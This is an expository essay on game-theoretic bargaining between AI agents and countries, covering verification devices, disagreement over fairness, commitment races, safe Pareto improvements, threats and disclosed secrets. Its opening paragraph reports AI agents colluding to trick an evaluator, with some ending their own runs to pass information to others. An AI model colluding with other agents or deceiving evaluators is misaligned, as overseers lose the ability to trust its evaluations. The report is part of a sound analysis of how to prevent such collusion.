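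The collusion that Duclaux and colleagues fear among AI agents is a deal of this kind. An agent tempted to report another's misconduct faces a Prisoner's Dilemma in which "cooperation" means both keep quiet. The researchers cite reports on the OpenAI–Hugging Face incidents of 2026, which describe agents working together to trick an evaluator. Some agents ended their own runs to get information for others. Duclaux and colleagues suggest that designers of such systems should control how much the agents can learn about each other.

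That advice conflicts with conditional disclosure, which requires bargainers to verify each other's commitments, whether they are honest or colluding. A device that checks only the other device cannot detect whether the agreement harms third parties. Only a person or institution outside the deal, such as a competition authority with access to the terms, can protect them.

### Incompatible ideas of fairness

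The folk theorem allows many agreements, so the players still have to settle on one. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) shows how reasonable standards for choosing can conflict. In one of its games, two players get 4 and 1 if both choose Bach, 2 each if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if their choices differ. Bach gives the highest total, and Stravinsky is best for the worse-off player. Tossing a fair coin to decide between the two gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which maximises the product of the players' payoffs, a standard that John Nash proposed in 1950.

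The two countries could disagree in a similar way. They might agree to share equally whatever peace saves, but disagree about whether to compare peace with war or with the outcome without devices. Compared with war, an equal division gives country 2 a share equal to its chance of winning, so a weak country 2 gets 0.3. Without devices, a weak country 2 would have accepted 0.2 and avoided war, so on that comparison there is nothing to share and it still gets 0.2. A strong country 2 gets 0.7 under both standards.

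If each country submits a device written for its own standard, the devices do not match, so country 2 refuses to admit the inspectors and fights, while country 1 offers nothing and strikes at random. The war destroys 0.2 and the strike another 0.2 on average, whatever country 2's strength. Without devices, the two countries would have lost only 0.1 on average. Devices with harsh punishments can therefore leave both countries worse off than no devices would, even when both want peace and disagree only about a tenth of the territory. The same happens if the countries agree on the terms but their devices fail to recognise each other.

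Stastny and colleagues found similar failures among AI agents trained separately. In games with a single obvious way to cooperate, the agents usually cooperated. In games like the one with Bach and Stravinsky, they did somewhat worse when they shared a standard of fairness and much worse when they didn't. In a game about collecting coins, some agents treated moves that followed a different standard as cheating and punished them.

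To prevent this, the researchers gave each agent a set of acceptable standards. An agent first checked whether its partner was following a different standard, and if so chose again from its set. It punished only behaviour it classed as cheating. Agents then failed to coordinate only when their sets had no standard in common. But flexible agents were easy to exploit. An agent that would accept either the highest total or a more equal division ended up with the more equal division whenever its partner would accept nothing else.

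### The race to commit first

Since flexible bargainers lose to rigid ones, each side may want to commit before the other. The folk theorem assumes that the players submit their devices simultaneously, which rules this out. If country 1 could publish its device first, it could demand the worst terms for country 2 and get almost 0.75 on average. If country 2 published first, country 1 would get little more than 0.4. Moving first rather than second is worth about 0.35 to each country, more than three times what peace saves.

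A country in a hurry may commit before it has checked the terms or tested whether its device works with the other side's. If both countries rush to make incompatible demands, they end up with the war and the blind strike.

Reading each other's programs does not solve this problem. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes two AI assistants choosing a meeting time. The first slot is worth 3 to one side and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both sides get 0.

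A rigid program always demands its owner's favourite meeting slot. A flexible one does the same unless it detects that its opponent is rigid, in which case it accepts the opponent's slot. When a rigid program faces a flexible one, the rigid program earns 3 and the flexible one earns 1. Two programs of the same type both demand their own owner's slot, so each earns 0. A player choosing between the two should therefore submit the rigid program if it thinks the other side is more than 25% likely to be flexible. If both players think so, both submit rigid programs and they never meet.

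### Improvements that both sides can accept

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a partial remedy in 2022 called a *safe Pareto improvement*. It changes a game so that every player does at least as well as they would have in the original, no matter how they would have played it. The players can accept the change without agreeing on how the original game would have turned out.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with a version of Chicken, in which each player either dares or swerves. One player can also concede completely, which gives it 0 and the other player 8. It would never do so by default, because swerving is always better for it. Before playing, both agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper and let what they wrote determine what they actually do.

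| What the players choose | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 each | −2 each |
| One dares and the other swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both swerve | 3 each | 4 each |

For example, if the player who can concede writes "swerve" and the other writes "dare", the first player concedes and receives 3 of the other's 8. Each new payoff equals half the old one plus 2.5, so the players face the same incentives and should choose as they would have before. Neither can lose by agreeing, whatever they expect the other to do. But the argument depends on people playing both games the same way, and somebody who stands to lose 2 instead of 9 might dare more often.

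The player who swerves still gets less than the one who dares. A safe Pareto improvement reduces the damage from a conflict but does not make a lopsided outcome fair.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that letting players pay each other makes such improvements considerably more common and larger in randomly generated games. If players can also sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on what they write, an improvement exists in almost any game in which one player's gain isn't always the other's loss. Their earlier paper, *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025), considers players who can prove how they would have played by default. Such players can find an improvement whenever their default play might waste something. But a bargainer's default plan is also a secret, and revealing it could hurt the bargainer if the agreement fell through.

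DiGiovanni and colleagues build the improvement into the programs. Each program computes what would happen if both sides used their default programs. If the result would be wasteful, each program lists the better outcomes it would accept, and its list can depend on how the other program makes its list. If the lists overlap, the programs choose an outcome from the overlap. Otherwise, they use their defaults.

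A player may worry that willingness to renegotiate will look like weakness. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that neither side loses by offering to renegotiate if both are certain that nobody will punish the offer. This holds at least for renegotiation up to the point where each side gets the lowest payoff it could have in any efficient outcome. In the meeting game, this guarantees each side a payoff of 1.

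That guarantee removes any reason for either side to be flexible. Once the worst result is 1 instead of 0, a rigid program earns 3 or 1, while a flexible one always earns 1. Both sides would submit rigid programs and get 1 each, although either of the first two slots would have given them 4 in total. The guarantee also offers no protection when two countries divide a territory. Giving everything to one country is efficient, so the other's guaranteed minimum is zero.

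These methods also assume that the players know each other's payoffs. DiGiovanni and colleagues mention that two countries could replace a war over territory with a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting the territory as it would have had of winning the war. Country 1 cannot set the odds without knowing how strong country 2 is, so country 2 would still have to disclose its strength. DiGiovanni and colleagues expect that conditional disclosure could extend their approach to games with secrets. They also warn that when one side moves first, its decision to offer renegotiation could reveal private information.

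### Refusing to reward threats

A bargainer can also commit never to accept less because of a threat. For example, country 2 could use its device to refuse any share below 0.6 if its army is strong or 0.2 if its army is weak, the shares it would get without devices. If country 1 sees this before it commits, it has no reason to threaten a blind strike, because carrying out the threat would give it 0.35 on average instead of 0.5.

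The refusal leaves country 2 worse off if country 1 has already committed. Suppose country 1's device offers a strong country 2 a share of 0.5, backed by the same threat. If country 2 refuses, it gets 0.45 instead of 0.5, and country 1 gets 0.15 instead of 0.5. Country 2 loses far less than country 1, so a reputation for refusing may be worth the loss, but it doesn't help a country that faces such a threat only once.

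The two sides also have to agree on what counts as a threat. Country 1 might say that its low offer is ordinary bargaining, and that a weak country 2 is making a threat by insisting on 0.6. Refusing to reward threats requires a baseline, and the two countries can disagree about the baseline just as they can about a fair division. If each treats the other's opening position as a threat, both will refuse to move and they will go to war.

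### Knowledge cannot be returned

Country 1 cannot unlearn the location of country 2's weak point, so its promise not to attack must last as long as the information remains useful. Suppose a strong country 2 accepts a share of 0.7 and reveals its weak point, but loses 0.3 if the promise ever fails. Fighting would give it 0.6, so the deal is better only if the chance of failure is below one third. If a new government or a collapsed treaty has a 4% chance of ending the promise each year, the chance of failure passes one third in the tenth year. If country 2 can move its weak point within five years, that chance is about 18% and the deal is still worth making.

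The promise must also cover indirect uses. If it applies only to the present dispute, country 1 can use the location to its advantage in the next one without attacking. If a strong country 2 fought, it would expect to lose another 0.3 to a strike, so country 1 could offer it 0.3 instead of 0.6. Similarly, a rival that promises not to approach the manufacturer's supplier could start a price war just before the supply contract expires, or give the supplier's name to a third firm that has made no promise.

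Such uses are hard to prove. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* studies commitments that an observer can check by watching what the players do, and argues that almost any outside enforcement requires commitments of this kind. An observer can check a promise not to attack, but not a promise not to think about the weak point when planning next year's budget. Even when its conduct is visible, the rival can claim that it would have acted the same way without the secret, or that it found the supplier's name by itself.

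The safest solution is to let the other side use the secret without learning it. In *sealed use*, trusted hardware receives the inspectors' report and reveals only the share that country 2 should get. That share may show how strong the army is, but not where the weak point is. This works when the other side needs the secret only to set a price, but not when it needs the secret afterwards, as a firm does when it takes over a factory and must order parts from the supplier.

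Deletion protects less, because a sealed environment can erase only the copies inside it. Once a person has read the secret or an agent has sent it elsewhere, no one can prove by deleting copies that it is gone. If the deal succeeds and the buyer receives the idea, deleting it no longer protects anything.

Repairing the weakness before disclosing it may be better. The manufacturer could sign up a second supplier, and country 2 could fortify its weak point. Suppose fortification costs 0.05. Country 2 can then admit the inspectors without a promise about the weak point, but it still needs a promise about terms. If it proves its strength first, country 1 will offer only 0.6. After paying for the repair, country 2 keeps 0.55, which is less than it would get by fighting without the repair. If country 1 has already committed to a share of 0.7, country 2 keeps 0.65. The repair also makes a blind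 strike harmless, so country 1 can no longer threaten one to push a strong country 2 below 0.6. But repairs take time, the other side may notice them, and some weaknesses can't be repaired.

Penalties work best against misuse that is easy to see. Country 1 gains 0.1 by attacking a known weak point, so a penalty slightly above 0.1 is enough if country 2 can always prove the breach. The penalty must exceed 0.2 if country 2 can prove only half of all breaches, and 1, the value of the whole territory, if it can prove only one in ten. Compensating country 2 requires more, because it loses 0.3 in each attack.

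### Who pays for mistakes

Even when both parties are honest, a protocol can fail because one of them has wrong information. A wrong prior usually hurts the side that commits to terms before it learns the other's type. Suppose country 1 thinks that half of all armies like country 2's are strong, when only a fifth are. It is offered a deal that gives country 2 a share equal to its chance of winning, and it signs because it expects 0.5 with or without the deal. The deal actually gives it 0.62 on average, while its old low offer would have given it 0.68. Country 2 knows its own strength and gains 0.1 from the deal whether it is strong or weak. Stastny and colleagues note that principles of good conduct may not settle which beliefs a reasonable agent should hold, so the countries could disagree about the odds as stubbornly as about fairness.

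Inspection errors can hurt either side. If the inspectors mistake a weak army for a strong one, country 1 concedes too much. If they mistake a strong army for a weak one, country 2's device has already bound it to accept 0.3, although it could have gotten 0.6 by fighting. A strong country 2 should therefore refuse this deal if it expects inspectors to make that mistake more than a quarter of the time. A right to a second inspection before the terms become final would reduce the risk.

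A false alarm occurs when a device wrongly flags an honest partner as a cheat, and the harm depends on the punishment. Under the same deal, if a false alarm leads to war and a blind strike, country 1 loses 0.15 on average and country 2 loses 0.25. If the devices only return the countries to ordinary bargaining, country 1 loses nothing on average and country 2 loses 0.1. The milder punishment still supports the deal, since country 2 does better by taking part and country 1 does no worse.

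The opposite error is to trust a fake. A strong country 2 that does this loses 0.3 and permanently reveals its weak point. It should prefer a cautious test, because it loses only a third as much from a mild false alarm and can try again. For example, if one check accepts 5% of fakes and rejects 5% of honest partners, a device that requires partners to pass two independent checks would accept only 0.25% of fakes but reject almost 10% of honest partners. But the checks may not be independent, because a program written to fool one may well fool the other.
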